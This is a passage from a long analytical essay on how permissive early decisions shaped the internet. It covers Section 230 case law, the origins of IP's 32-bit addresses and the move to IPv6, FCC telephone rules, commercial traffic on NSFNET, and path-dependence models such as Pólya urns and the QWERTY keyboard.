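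Commentators disagree about whether the 26 words of Section 230 already ruled out distributor liability. The Cato Institute thinks the judges interpreted the section faithfully, and the text gives this view some support. Congress wrote that it wanted the internet market to stay "unfettered by Federal or State regulation", and lawyers had long used "publisher" in a broad sense that included distributors. FindLaw's *Zeran v. AOL* argues that the appeals court went well beyond the statute and its history when it found a general aim of promoting free speech in a provision designed to encourage screening. The trial judge in that case had already ruled out distributor liability on narrower grounds, so AOL would probably have won even with a more cautious appeals court.

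Some other judges agreed with Zeran that distributor liability had survived. A lower California court ruled that way, but the state's supreme court reversed it in 2006 in *Barrett v. Rosenthal*. Florida's highest court sided with AOL in a similar case, *Doe v. AOL*, in 2001, over a dissent. By then the Fourth Circuit's opinion was the leading precedent, and later courts that followed it were not interpreting the text independently. If the first appeals court had ruled for Zeran, American law could easily have settled on notice and removal. Congress overturned *Stratton Oakmont*, but the courts probably contributed more than half of what makes the American shield unusual.

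### What an early dismissal saves

A company that wins a lawsuit in the United States usually still pays its own lawyers. *Primer*, from the start-up lobbying group Engine, estimates the cost of defending a case over a user's post at each stage, based on interviews with lawyers. A motion to dismiss, which asks the judge to end the case before anyone gathers evidence, costs $15,000 to $80,000. Taking the case through discovery, the exchange of documents and testimony before trial, costs $100,000 to $500,000 or more.

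A service that faces 100 such suits in a year spends between $1.5 million and $8 million if judges dismiss them all early, and between $10 million and $50 million if they all go through discovery, even if it wins every case. A service with ten times as many posts and suits would save ten times as much from early dismissal, so its saving per post would be the same. But small firms are less able to pay for litigation, since a single case that reaches discovery can cost more than a young company is worth.

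Early dismissal also gives plaintiffs less reason to bring weak cases. A plaintiff with a hopeless claim can demand a settlement of up to the cost of defending it, so the claim is worth much more when a defence costs $200,000 than when it costs $30,000.

Some industry estimates take this reasoning too far. The Disruptive Competition Project, in *A Ruling Against Google in Gonzalez Could Create a "World of Lawsuits"*, assumes that one tweet in a million would lead to a suit if Section 230's protection were weaker. At 500 million tweets a day and $100,000 a suit, Twitter alone would spend $18.25 billion a year. That is 182,500 suits a year against one company, whereas Ardia found 184 decisions nationwide in almost fourteen years. Many suits never produce a written decision, and Section 230 discourages people from filing, but those two factors seem unlikely to explain so large a gap.

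Ardia's figures also show that Section 230 often works less cleanly than in the 100-suit example. Judges found that it blocked at least one claim in about 60% of decisions. In another 24% they did not address it, usually because the case failed for some other reason. In the remaining one in six or so, a judge considered Section 230 and found that it did not cover at least one claim, most often because the defendant had written or was otherwise responsible for the content. Courts took nearly a year on average to rule on the defence. Ardia could count only cases that reached a judge, so the figures leave out suits that were never filed, where a law that deters lawsuits has much of its effect.

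### Did it build the American internet industry?

*How Law Made Silicon Valley* (Chander, 2014) makes the best-known academic case that laws such as Section 230 helped American internet firms succeed. Chander points out that universities and venture capital, the usual explanations for Silicon Valley, do more to explain why the industry grew in California instead of, say, Boston than why American firms came to dominate internet services worldwide. In the 1990s, American judges and legislators reduced the legal risks of internet businesses, while Europe, Japan and South Korea kept or imposed stricter rules. An investor in 2005 who was considering a site full of other people's photos and videos had to consider whether lawsuits might wipe out the whole investment, and in the United States that was usually unlikely.

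Chander's comparison covers liability for users' posts, copyright and privacy together, and several of its most striking examples are about copyright. Google and Yahoo put their search servers outside Japan because they feared that search engines were illegal under Japanese copyright law, and a Japanese professor told students to publish their software abroad. Section 230 does not cover copyright, so it cannot have given American firms that advantage. Chander also warns that the same law may work differently in a country with different norms and enforcement. The research received funding from Google, which Chander acknowledges. South Korea, one of the strict countries, produced Naver and Kakao, which grew very large serving mostly Koreans. Language and the size of the home market could explain that pattern at least as well as liability law.

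Masnick tried to estimate the effect in a report that the Copia Institute published with NetChoice, a trade association for online businesses. Between 2005 and 2007, investors put four to six times as much money into web platforms in the United States as in the EU. American venture funds had raised about twice as much as European ones around 1999 and 2000, so Masnick halved the ratio and concluded that American legal protections had doubled or tripled investment. But halving the ratio adjusts only for the difference in venture funding. The estimate would also include the effects of the larger American market and anything else that made American investors especially keen on web platforms.

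The report's other headline figures overstate the American advantage in its own data. According to the report, American platforms were five times as likely as European ones to raise more than $10 million and nearly ten times as likely to raise more than $100 million. Of the 27,538 American companies it counted, 2,680 (9.7%) raised more than $10 million, compared with 466 (3.8%) of the 12,381 European ones. An American company was therefore about 2.6 times as likely to raise more than $10 million. For $100 million, the multiple is about 3.9. The published figures compare the number of successful companies in each place without adjusting for the United States having more than twice as many companies.

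Music streaming is a better test, because it depends on copyright rules that are similar on both sides of the Atlantic. European streaming companies raised about $900 million between 2000 and 2014, and American ones about $300 million. If Europe had simply been a bad place to raise money, it should have lagged in music too. But the European total depends heavily on Spotify and Deezer, and two companies can succeed for reasons unrelated to law. In *Don't Shoot The Message Board*, Techdirt's summary of the report, Masnick adds that investment usually rose in countries that strengthened their protections and fell in those that weakened them, but that stronger protections made little visible difference in places without an established start-up scene, such as Argentina. This is consistent with the protections helping industries that already have money and talent.

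The internet was already growing before Section 230 passed in 1996, which weakens the larger claims about the law's effects. Congress wrote in the law that internet services "have flourished" with little regulation, and according to the Fourth Circuit, about 40 million people were online by 1997. Cheap computers and the web would have kept bringing people online however the courts ruled on defamation.

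### What other law would have done

Some of the protection would have existed without the statute. In 1959 the Supreme Court ruled that a state could not punish a bookseller for stocking an obscene book without showing that the seller knew what was in it, because booksellers would otherwise stock only what they had time to inspect. Five years later it protected *The New York Times* from a suit over a paid advertisement that the paper had barely checked. New York's highest court also retreated from *Stratton Oakmont* without needing Section 230 in *Lunney v. Prodigy* (1999), a case about messages someone posted in another person's name, when it ruled for Prodigy under ordinary defamation law.

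The trade group Internet Association (2020) reviewed more than 500 decisions and found that Section 230 was the main basis for the ruling in only 42%. Many of the other cases failed because the plaintiff had no valid claim. The Association published the review to rebut the charge that the law gives companies blanket immunity, but the findings also suggest that platforms would have won many of their cases without the law. In 2023 the Supreme Court rejected a suit that accused Twitter of aiding terrorists, without relying on Section 230.

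The law professor Eric Goldman argues in *Comments on the Internet Association's Empirical Study of Section 230 Cases* (2020) that even where other law would lead to the same result, weakening Section 230 makes that result more expensive to reach. A defence based on what a company knew usually requires discovery, whereas one based on who wrote the post can often succeed on the plaintiff's complaint alone. It is also unclear whether the First Amendment would have protected a service that ignored a complaint about a post. Ardia thinks it might require more than the old bookseller standard, but the Supreme Court has not had to decide, because Congress passed Section 230 first.

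The conservative think tank American Compass goes further and calls Section 230 a "minor provision" that "has played only a small role" in the digital transformation. This seems right for much of the digital economy. Online shops selling their own stock, streaming services that license films and companies that rent out computing power would have needed little help from the law. The trade group behind the Twitter estimate claims far too much when it says that the whole $3.7 trillion American digital economy rests on it. "Small" seems wrong for services made almost entirely of users' posts, such as review sites, forums and social networks. But their realistic alternative was something like Europe's notice rule, under which Facebook and YouTube have operated profitably there for years. Without Section 230, these services might have started more slowly and deleted posts more quickly, and the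 smallest forums might have closed, but services of this kind would probably still have existed.

### The critics' account

In *The First Amendment Meets the Virtual Public Square*, Stanger (2024) credits Section 230 with the success of Facebook, Twitter, Amazon and eBay, and blames it for harm to children and democracy. Newspapers and broadcasters chose what they carried and took responsibility for it. Social media companies decide who sees users' posts, with advertising revenue in mind, but take no responsibility for them. Stanger wants Congress to repeal the section.

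Section 230's share of the industry's harms is uncertain, as is its share of the industry's success. Stanger cites the Surgeon General's 2023 warning about social media and children's mental health, but a teenager can lose sleep over hundreds of lawful posts, and no one could have sued over those posts under the old law of publishers and distributors either. Social media also spread in countries that give platforms weaker legal protection, and politicians there worry about the same effects. Some American courts have begun to allow claims that a service's design is harmful. These claims are different because they do not depend on any one post.

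The harm is easier to trace where a service knew about unlawful material and did little. Courts at first protected Backpage, a classified site that ran ads for sex with trafficked children, though they sometimes said they regretted it. Later courts found that the site had rewritten ads to hide what was being sold, which made it partly their author. Prosecutors won convictions against its owners in 2023. Cox himself complains that some judges extended the immunity to sites that seemed complicit in crimes, which the law was never supposed to cover.

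Zeran's case is simpler, since nobody suggested that AOL had helped the hoaxer. Zeran knew which posts were hurting him and told the only company that could remove them. The Fourth Circuit pointed out that he could still sue whoever had written the posts, but he did not know who that was. Most of the plaintiffs in Ardia's study could identify the author and sue, though few of them won. For those who could not identify the author, a European-style rule would have given the service a reason to act on their complaints, but also to act on dishonest ones.

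## Early internet decisions: open protocols, cheap access and commercial traffic

Section 230 protected companies that ran websites, but they also needed a network that would carry new services, and customers who could afford to stay online. American engineers and officials had provided both, mostly before the public had heard of the web. Four of their decisions get much of the credit or blame: the open design of the internet's protocols, the length of its addresses, the telephone regulator's treatment of data services, and the opening of a publicly funded network to commercial traffic.

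### Open to any network and any use

In the 1970s the Defense Department's research agency (ARPA, later DARPA) wanted users of an experimental radio network to reach the large computers on ARPANET, which ran over telephone lines. According to *The Design Philosophy of the DARPA Internet Protocols* (Clark, 1988), the designers left both networks as they were and joined them with gateways, now called routers. A gateway passed small packets of data from one network to the next and required very little of either. Different organisations could run the networks. Nobody owned or licensed the Internet Protocol (IP), the common format for the packets, so any network could adopt it. The agencies that paid for the early networks still decided who could connect to them, so this openness mattered most once commercial networks appeared.

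The designers also left most of the work to the computers at the network's edges. Saltzer, Reed and Clark (1984) set out the reasoning, called the end-to-end argument, in *End-to-End Arguments in System Design*, using the example of copying a file. Computer A reads the file from its disk, splits it into packets and sends them. Computer B reassembles the packets and writes the file to its own disk. A disk fault, software bug, memory error or lost packet could damage the file along the way.

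A perfectly reliable network would prevent lost packets, but not the other faults. To be sure of the copy, B would still have to read it back from its disk, calculate a checksum (a short number that almost always changes if the data change) and send the result to A, which starts again if it doesn't match A's own checksum. With this check, the file arrives intact whether or not the network is reliable, so reliability inside the network only reduces the number of retries.

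Programmers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology assumed that transfers were safe because their network checked packets on each hop between gateways. But one faulty gateway swapped a pair of bytes about once per million bytes while copying data within its own memory, where nothing checked them. The errors corrupted parts of an operating system's source code, and the owners had to compare their files with old listings by hand.

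Saltzer and colleagues argued from correctness and cost, but the design also left people free to invent. Because the network only moves packets, anyone can write a new kind of program without changing the network or asking its operators. CompuServe and Prodigy, by contrast, decided which services their customers could use. The internet's open technical default was therefore a permissive choice.

The early internet also relied on the computers at its edges to behave well. Clark ranked the designers' goals by importance. Surviving the loss of networks came first, because the military might use the system in wartime, and keeping account of who used what came last. Security was not on the list, which Clark called "somewhat odd" in comments added in 2013. Clark put security first when drawing up goals for a new architecture around 2008.

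Spam was one harmful result of this trust. Early email systems did not check whether a message came from the address it displayed, and sending a million messages cost hardly more than sending one. Recipients and their email providers paid for the filtering. Clark concedes that the network had few ways to control a misbehaving computer.

The end-to-end argument allowed for security, but Saltzer and colleagues thought that encryption belonged in the programs at each end. If the network encrypted the data, users would have to trust it with their keys, the data would be exposed on arrival, and the receiving program would still have to check who had sent it. Most early programs, however, had no such protection.

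Vint Cerf, who ran the internet programme at ARPA, gave practical reasons for leaving security out of the original protocols in the South China Morning Post's *The internet was born with two major flaws*. In 1976 and 1977, when Cerf was trying to finish the protocols, researchers published the first practical methods for exchanging encrypted messages with strangers. Most early users were students, who would probably have lost their encryption keys, and the difficulty might have put people off. Cerf also maintains that engineers could add security later. They did so quite successfully for web pages, with the encrypted protocol HTTPS, but proving who somebody is remains a serious problem.

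By 2000 the internet's open design was under pressure. Clark and Blumenthal (2000), in *Rethinking the Design of the Internet*, warned that the demands of a more commercial, consumer-oriented internet could compromise its original principles. Firewalls, for example, protect computers by blocking traffic they do not recognise, which hinders attackers but also anyone introducing a new kind of traffic.

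### Enough addresses for an experiment

Every IP packet carries the numerical address of its destination. In 1976 and 1977 the designers argued about how long the addresses should be. One camp wanted 32 bits, which allows about 4.3 billion (2³²) addresses. Another wanted 128 bits, which allows about 3.4 × 10³⁸. A third, which included the computer scientist Danny Cohen, wanted addresses of variable length.

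Variable-length addresses would have lasted longest, but a router would have had to work out where each part of a packet began before processing it. Clark recalls that this made it hard for routers to keep up with lines of 1.5 megabits per second. Long fixed addresses seemed wasteful. Every packet carries both the sender's and the receiver's address, so 128-bit addresses would have added 24 bytes to each one.

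After a year without agreement, Cerf chose 32 bits for IP addresses. In *When did "32" bits for IP register as "not enough"?* (2019), he explained that the project was only four years old, had harder problems to solve, and could not spare the effort to build and test another packet format. Thirty-two bits allowed about 4.3 billion addresses, which was plenty for testing the design. In a discussion transcribed as *Vint Cerf on the Origins of 32-bit IP Addressing*, he joked that even the Defense Department did not need 4.3 billion of anything.

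Cerf expected to design a production version if the trial succeeded, but "we sort of neglected that step," he wrote in *IPv4 address size debate* (Cerf, 2009). Nextgov (2010) reported that he told an audience that "the problem is the experiment never ended."

The address length was a limit rather than a permission. An engineer set it in a hurry, and later engineers had to work around it. But the decision was as small and provisional as any of the permissive ones, and the length became very hard to change even though nobody wanted to keep it.

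Changing the protocol had once been easy. ARPANET's first protocol had 8-bit addresses, enough for 256 machines. The network's operators replaced it on 1 January 1983 by shutting down every machine and restarting it with the new protocol, according to *IPv6* (2026) by Geoff Huston, chief scientist of APNIC, the Asia-Pacific internet address registry. Huston (2024) writes in *The IPv6 Transition* that by 1990 the internet was doubling in size every year, and forecasters expected the most sought-after class of addresses to run out in 1994.

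Engineers responded by handing out addresses in blocks closer in size to what each network needed, and by letting many devices share one address, a technique called network address translation (NAT). They also designed IPv6, which has 128-bit addresses, to succeed the existing version, IPv4, and published its full specification in 1998.

An IPv6 device cannot communicate directly with an IPv4 device. A network that adopts IPv6 therefore has to keep running IPv4 until nearly everyone else has switched, and it gets few benefits until then, because IPv6 is no faster or more secure. Early attempts to send IPv6 packets inside IPv4 ones went badly. One method failed 20–30% of the time, largely because the internet had become less open to new uses and firewalls rejected the unfamiliar packets.

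Address sharing also worked too well. In 2024 about 20 billion devices shared some 3 billion IPv4 addresses, or about seven per address. The central pool of unused addresses ran out in 2011, but companies could still buy addresses for $26 to $42 each in 2024.

In 2026, IPv6 reached about half of internet users, depending on the measure. *18 Years Later, IPv6 Reaches Majority* (Ford, 2026) reports that the share of people reaching Google over IPv6 passed 50% for the first time on 28 March. APNIC's *Google hits 50% IPv6* (2026) puts the worldwide figure at 42%, because it weights each country by its number of internet users. Adoption ranges from 73% in France to 10% in Spain, and Brazil reached 60% in October, according to Telecompaper's *Brazil achieves milestone as 60% of internet users adopt IPv6*.

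Less of the traffic has moved to IPv6, because a connection uses it only if both ends support it. In China, 77% of internet users had IPv6 at the end of 2025, but it carried only 35% of traffic in June 2026, according to Xinhua (宫, 2026, *我国IPv6活跃用户数达8.69亿*). IPv6 makes up only about 10% of traffic at a large exchange in Seattle, where networks pass traffic to one another (Bush, 2026, *More than half of google traffic is now ipv6*). Huston calculates that if adoption kept rising at its 2020–24 rate, the transition would finish in late 2045, 68 years after Cerf's decision.

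The internet kept growing despite its short addresses, and Huston estimates that it now connects some 40 billion devices. But the shortage of addresses changed how it works. A laptop behind a shared address can easily contact a server, but strangers cannot easily contact the laptop, so anyone who wants to offer a service usually rents space on a machine with its own public address. Huston thinks this turned the internet into a network of clients and servers. Ordinary users therefore lost some of the freedom that the open design had given them.

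### The line between telephone calls and computing

Until the 1990s, most households could reach a distant computer only by telephone, and AT&T controlled most of the American telephone system. Its rules forbade customers to attach devices it had not supplied. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) struck down that ban in 1968 in a case about the Carterfone, a device that linked telephones to mobile radios. From 1975, manufacturers could sell equipment directly to the public if it met technical standards, which made modems much easier to use. Oxman (1999), in *The FCC and the Unregulation of the Internet*, a staff paper for the commission, argues that without those rules the internet would probably have been unable to develop. That seems too strong, since people could already connect a computer by pressing the telephone handset into an acoustic coupler.

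In 1966 the FCC had also begun the first of its Computer Inquiries, to decide whether to regulate computer services sold over telephone lines in the same way as telephone companies. In 1971 it decided not to. The second inquiry, completed in 1980, distinguished more clearly between "basic" and "enhanced" services. Cannon explains in *Where Internet Service Providers and Telephone Companies Compete* that a basic service only transmits a customer's information, while an enhanced service processes it, changes it or supplies new information. When someone phones in to check voicemail, the call is basic and the voicemail is enhanced. Internet access counted as enhanced, so a firm could sell it without the obligations of a telephone company.

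This freedom depended on strict rules for the telephone companies, which had to offer competing data firms the same lines on the same terms as their own data businesses. At first they also had to run those businesses as separate subsidiaries. Without these rules, a local monopoly could have shut out competitors by refusing to sell them lines or overcharging for them.

The Computer Inquiries may get too much credit. Blevins (2016), in *The FCC and the "Pre-Internet"*, argues that less famous rulings of the 1960s and 1970s did more, because they let customers attach devices, connect private networks and share or resell lines. The data industry was already growing when the FCC adopted the final rules in 1980, so Blevins considers them more an effect of that growth than a cause. Blevins also finds that the inquiries helped because computer firms used them to document how badly telephone lines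 served their needs. Early in 1970, for instance, AT&T cut its minimum charge from three minutes to one because computers often sent data in short bursts.

### The access-charge exemption

When an American made a long-distance call, the long-distance company paid the local telephone companies at both ends for each minute. Regulators let these access charges exceed the cost of the service, and the surplus helped keep rural telephone service affordable. In 1983 the FCC had to decide whether enhanced services, which also used local lines to reach customers, should pay the charges too. It decided to treat these services as ordinary business customers, who paid a flat monthly fee for each line. Telephone companies later tried and failed to end the exemption.

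If the charge had been 5 cents a minute and internet providers had passed it on in full, a customer who spent 20 hours (1,200 minutes) online in a month would have paid $60 on top of a subscription that cost about $20 in the late 1990s. Each further hour would have cost $3, instead of nothing under the exemption. At 1 cent a minute, the same customer would have paid only $12 extra, so the exemption's effect depends heavily on what the charge would have been.

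Cheap access also depended on how households paid for local calls. Most Americans paid a flat monthly fee, under rules that came mainly from state regulators. In Britain, callers paid by the minute even for a local call to their internet provider. If local calls had also cost 5 cents a minute, the American customer would have paid $80 a month even with the exemption from access charges, and $140 without it. An hour online cost nothing extra only because Americans had both flat-rate calls and the exemption, and the FCC was responsible only for the exemption.

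As evidence that cheap access mattered, Oxman notes that American internet providers earned more than $15 billion in 1998, while providers in all of Europe, which had more people, earned $4 billion. But British customers also paid their telephone company for the time they spent online, and that money probably did not count as providers' revenue, so the comparison understates European spending. Oxman also blames weak competition between telephone companies for the price of a permanent one-megabit line in Britain, which could cost upwards of $64,000 a year, tens of thousands more than in the United States. Some of the gap therefore came from differences in competition rather than from the exemption.

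### Commercial traffic on NSFNET

From the mid-1980s the National Science Foundation (NSF), the government agency that funds scientific research, paid for NSFNET, a backbone connecting regional university networks across the country. From 1988 to mid-1990, the network's acceptable use policy required all use to support "scientific research and other scholarly activities". In June 1990 the NSF changed the required purpose to supporting "research and education in and among academic institutions" through access to unique resources and chances to collaborate.

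The new wording of the acceptable use policy did not mention business, but the network engineer John Curran (2015) recalls in *AUP revision to allow commercial traffic* that it was enough to let providers stop asking new customers about their research purpose. Before the change, officials had asked obviously commercial organisations whether they directly supported research, as a company's laboratory might. Several months after a further change, which Curran dates to 1991, the people handling connections learned that they could assume these organisations did.

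Wholly commercial networks were still not supposed to send traffic over the backbone, Curran adds, and ANS CO+RE sold commercial access to the same equipment. Other commercial providers exchanged traffic at a separate meeting point, the Commercial Internet Exchange.

In 1992 Congress passed a one-paragraph amendment that let the NSF support networks carrying substantial traffic unrelated to research, as long as the other uses would "tend to increase the overall capabilities of the networks" for research and education. Stephen Wolff, who ran the agency's networking programme, explained the result to a mailing list in *what has NSF done to follow congressional AUP mandate?* (Wolff, 1993). He wrote that private carriers would take over the ordinary long-distance traffic and that the new exchange points would admit every provider on equal terms. He added that the NSF had not updated the old policy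 but had "all but done away with it". In 1994 five commercial backbones began to replace NSFNET.

As with household farming in China, the formal rule followed practices officials had already begun to allow. The amendment made the new arrangement lawful and secure, but it probably did not decide whether the internet would become commercial. Companies were already selling access and exchanging traffic outside the NSF's network, and the NSF wanted to hand over its backbone. A strict ban might have delayed commercialization by a year or two, and it would have done more damage if universities, which had many of the early users, had remained cut off from commercial networks.

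### Other causes, and Europe

The internet grew no faster after the web took off and the NSF opened its network to commercial traffic. Huston says that it was already doubling every year in 1990. According to Oxman, the number of connected computers rose from 1.3 million in 1993 to more than 16 million four years later, or about 1.9 times a year. The NSF's decision still mattered, because a network limited to researchers would eventually have run out of new users, and commercial traffic allowed the growth to continue.

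Similarly, the access-charge exemption was ten years old when the first commercial web browser appeared. In the early 1980s a typical modem sent about 300 bits per second, so a 30-kilobyte web page would have taken more than 13 minutes to load. A 28,800-bit modem of the mid-1990s could load it in about eight seconds. Cheap access was of little use to most households until computers and modems improved. After that, the exemption was probably worth much more than in 1983.

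Public money was essential too, because the freedom to use the protocols and the backbone would have meant little if neither had existed. The Defense Department paid for the protocols and the NSF paid for the backbone. Oxman's paper gives the FCC a good deal of credit but calls these two agencies' contributions the federal government's most notable.

The court-ordered break-up of AT&T at the start of 1984 separated local telephone companies from the long-distance business. Blevins argues that competition had started to help earlier, when AT&T feared new rivals such as MCI, which won permission in 1969 to sell private lines between cities. Blevins considers the credible threat of competition the main reason telephone companies improved their networks for data. Britain's expensive leased lines fit this explanation, but they are only one example.

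European governments and telephone companies had ambitions for online services too. In the early 1980s France's state telephone authority launched Minitel, which gave millions of households free terminals for looking up telephone numbers, buying train tickets and chatting. It charged users by the minute, and for a decade it brought far more of the French public online than the internet did. But the authority controlled the central switching and billing, and the terminals were built only for Minitel, so anyone who wanted to offer something that did not suit the system needed a different network. Minitel closed in 2012, long after most of its users had moved to the web.

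Many European governments also favoured OSI, a rival family of protocols developed by international standards bodies. The OSI standards were public too, and according to Huston, some internet engineers in the early 1990s wanted to switch to one of them to solve the address shortage. This makes it harder to credit the open design entirely to the Americans. If ARPA had never published its protocols, OSI or something like it might have provided an open network, though probably later. The web came from CERN, a physics laboratory near Geneva.

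British policymakers were already reconsidering metered internet access when Oxman wrote in 1999. Britain later adopted flat-rate access, and Britons are now about as likely as Americans to be online. The American telephone rules therefore probably brought cheap access forward by several years for ordinary users. Those years may have mattered more for companies, because American firms could build large audiences at home while many Europeans were still paying by the minute.

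## How a small permission grows

Faster modems and the web made the access-charge exemption far more valuable than it had been in 1983. A permission can grow because of outside events like these, or because of its own effects. Users may attract more users, other places may copy the rule, firms may invest on the assumption that it will last, and the people who profit from it may become strong enough to defend it.

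### Users, neighbours and investors

Economists speak of increasing returns when each adoption of something makes the next one more likely or more valuable. *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* (Pierson, 2000) describes four sources of them, taken from the economist Brian Arthur. High set-up costs are spread over more people. People get better at whatever they practise. They may gain from using what others use, as telephone users did. And they may pick the option they expect to win, which helps it to win. The internet's protocols benefited from all four, probably most from the gains of using what others use, because each network that joined gave the rest more people to reach.

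According to Puffert, in *Path Dependence*, the railway engineer George Stephenson set his rails 4 feet 8½ inches apart because he had worked on a coal tramway near Newcastle that used that width. Later railways nearly always adopted the gauge of the lines they connected to, even when their own engineers preferred another, and over half the world's routes now use Stephenson's. Villages near Xiaogang, by contrast, could farm by household whatever other villages did, and they switched because they had seen their neighbour's harvest. That kind of copying tends to stop when the results disappoint, whereas a railway has to match its neighbours even if the gauge is poor.

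Investment can keep a rule in place after its purpose has gone. In nineteenth-century Britain, collieries owned many of the wagons that carried their coal, and regulations made the railways haul those wagons at set rates or pay heavy compensation. The owners could therefore run small, outdated wagons without bearing the costs this imposed on the railways. Puffert cites the historian Peter Scott's estimate that larger, railway-owned wagons would have cut the railways' operating costs by about 56%. The small wagons lasted until the state nationalised both industries after the Second World War, partly because of regulation and partly because the railways would have saved little until most of the old wagons had gone.

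### Drawing balls from an urn

A simple model called a Pólya urn shows why timing matters so much when returns increase. An urn starts with one red ball and one blue ball. Someone draws a ball at random, returns it with another of the same colour, and repeats this thousands of times. Red might stand for people using a newly permitted service and blue for people using the alternative. The share of red balls eventually settles down, but every final share from 0 to 100% is equally likely, so the average is 50%.

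Now suppose one red ball is added by hand before the first draw, so that red has two balls out of three. The next draw is red with probability 2/3, which takes red's share to 3/4, and blue with probability 1/3, which takes it to 2/4. Red's expected share after the draw is therefore 2/3 × 3/4 + 1/3 × 2/4 = 2/3, the same as before. This holds for every draw, so red's expected final share equals its current share. The extra ball has raised it from 50% to 67%. In an urn that already holds 50 balls of each colour, the same extra ball raises it to only 51/101, or about 50.5%.

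| Urn before the extra red ball | Red's expected final share, with the ball | Chance that red ends with more than half |
|---|---|---|
| 1 red, 1 blue | 66.7% | 75% |
| 10 red, 10 blue | 52.4% | 59% |
| 50 red, 50 blue | 50.5% | 54% |

The early ball raises red's average final share about 34 times as much as the late one, but the outcome is much harder to predict. Even with the extra ball, red ends up in the minority in a quarter of the games that start with one ball of each colour. In the urn of a hundred, red's final share will almost certainly be between 40% and 61%, whether or not anyone adds a ball. A small change therefore has the largest effect when the outcome is least predictable, much as Collingridge said of new technologies. A legislator, unlike the player, cannot count the balls, and in 1996 it was hard to tell whether the internet was more like the urn of two or the urn of a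 hundred.

The urn differs from real policy in other ways too. Page (2006), in *Path Dependence*, points out that the order of the draws doesn't matter, so three reds and a blue leave the same urn whichever came first. With Section 230 the order of events probably did matter, because later courts followed the first federal appeals court to rule. Neither colour has an advantage in the basic urn, but in one of Page's variations one colour multiplies so much faster than the other that it fills almost the whole urn whatever the early draws were, and an extra ball of the slower colour changes nothing in the long run. A government can also intervene later, which is like adding fifty blue balls at once.

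### Lock-in and the typewriter keyboard

The urn usually ends up with a mix of red and blue. *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983) presents a model in which one technology eventually attracts every new buyer. Buyers arrive in random order, half preferring technology A and half preferring B, and each technology becomes more valuable as more people use it. In Puffert's numerical example, a buyer's favourite starts out worth 10 and the other technology 8, and each adoption adds 0.1 to the value of the technology adopted. At first everyone buys their favourite. But once A is more than 20 buyers ahead, its lead outweighs the 2-point difference in taste, so even people who prefer B choose A, and each purchase widens the gap.

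Suppose a government gives everyone who buys B a benefit worth 1 point, such as a fee exemption. If the benefit starts before anyone has bought, B needs a lead of about 10 buyers to take the market and A needs about 30, so B's chance of winning rises from a half to three-quarters. If the government waits until A is 100 buyers ahead, even B's natural customers are 8 points better off with A, so a 1-point exemption achieves nothing.

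This is path dependence, in which the outcome depends on the order of early events as well as on present conditions. Arthur concluded that the worse technology may win, that nobody can predict the winner from supply and demand, and that modest taxes or subsidies will not dislodge it. By "small events" Arthur meant anything too fine-grained for an observer's model to include, which makes such events hard to spot in advance.

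*Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) gives the best-known example. The inventor Christopher Sholes rearranged the keys of an early typewriter to stop its metal typebars from jamming, and Remington took over the manufacture in 1873. By 1880 there were only about 5,000 such machines in the United States, and rivals were selling designs that did not need Sholes's layout. In the late 1880s, instructors began to teach touch typing on Remington's keyboard. Employers bought the machines that typists knew, which led more typists to learn the same layout. Manufacturers could change their keys cheaply but typists could not easily retrain, so manufacturers adopted the layout typists knew, and by the mid-1890s the industry was settling on QWERTY.

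David thought the industry had settled on the wrong keyboard. August Dvorak and a colleague patented a different layout in 1932, and David cited US Navy experiments in which its extra speed repaid the cost of retraining within ten days. But Liebowitz and Margolis (1998) report in *Path Dependence* that Dvorak himself, then a lieutenant commander, supervised the Navy study, which they call "transparently rigged". A 1956 government test of 20 typists found no case for switching. Later estimates of the Dvorak layout's advantage range from 2–6% to about 10%.

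Liebowitz and Margolis also doubt, more generally, that people often stay with an inferior option when a better one is known and worth the cost of switching, because somebody could make money by fixing the mistake. They do accept that early choices often persist, and that people often regret them once they know more. Suppose A is worth 10 points to its first user and B only 4, but B improves three times as fast with use. If everyone chooses separately, they all choose A. But an owner of B could spend about 63 points on discounts for the first 20 buyers. B would then be as good as A was at the start, and the owner could recover the money from later customers.

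In the newest contribution to the dispute, *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Galbraith and Kay (2025) deny that QWERTY was an accident. They report that typing Mark Twain's *Life on the Mississippi* on Sholes's machine would have used neighbouring typebars in succession only 146 times, compared with 2,358 times with Dvorak's layout. This shows that the design was good for its time, but its history still fits path dependence quite well, since people kept the layout after the jamming problem had changed. Galbraith and Kay also point out that computer users can now rearrange their keys and seldom do, but they would still have to relearn to type. QWERTY is therefore decent evidence that early choices persist, though not that they do much damage.

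### Rules that build their own support

Nobody owns a better liability law, so nobody can subsidise its first users as an entrepreneur can with a better keyboard. Liebowitz and Margolis concede that they are "less sanguine" about lock-in where new law grows out of old law. Pierson builds a wider argument on this difference between markets and law. Citizens who dislike a law cannot buy a different one. Politicians tend to think about the next election, constitutions are designed to make change difficult, and it is often unclear which policy caused which result. Whoever holds power can also use it to gain more. People adapt to the rules they have, and Pierson borrows an example from the economic historian Douglass North, who observed that people invest in becoming good pirates where the rules reward piracy.

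Political scientists use the term "policy feedback" for a policy's effect on later politics. Page gives the example of American health insurance, drawing on the work of the political scientist Jacob Hacker. President Roosevelt had won public pensions but not national health care. During the Second World War, the government stopped firms from raising wages but left them free to offer benefits. Firms short of workers began to offer health insurance, unions and employees came to expect it, and a health-care system developed that served firms better than it served individuals. This very small permission grew partly by making the alternative worse, because individual plans suffered as employers' plans spread.

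Policies can also strengthen their opponents. In another of Page's urn models, each draw adds a ball of the opposite colour. Whichever colour is ahead is drawn more often and so adds more of the other, and the urn always returns to half and half, even if it starts with an extra red ball. Page suggests that politics sometimes works like this, with a victory for one side rallying the other. Pierson's argument is mainly theoretical and does not establish how often policies build support and how often they provoke a backlash.

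### "Early plasticity, later rigidity"

In the 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*, the philosopher William MacAskill applies a similar idea to whole societies, comparing history to molten glass that people can blow into many shapes until it hardens. Schliesser (2022), in *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3*, calls three claims behind this image contentious: that society is fairly plastic now, that people can shape its future values, and that history follows a pattern of "early plasticity, later rigidity".

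Critics of this view often reply that the effects of any one decision fade over time. Page cites the ergodic theorem, a mathematical result that gives conditions under which they must. If a system has a limited number of possible states, the odds of moving between them never change, and it can eventually get from any state to any other, its long-run pattern does not depend on where it started. Suppose a legislature has a 5% chance each year of withdrawing a permission that exists, and a 5% chance of granting one that does not. A country that starts with the permission is 35 percentage points more likely to have it ten years later than a country that starts without it. After fifty years, the difference is half a point.

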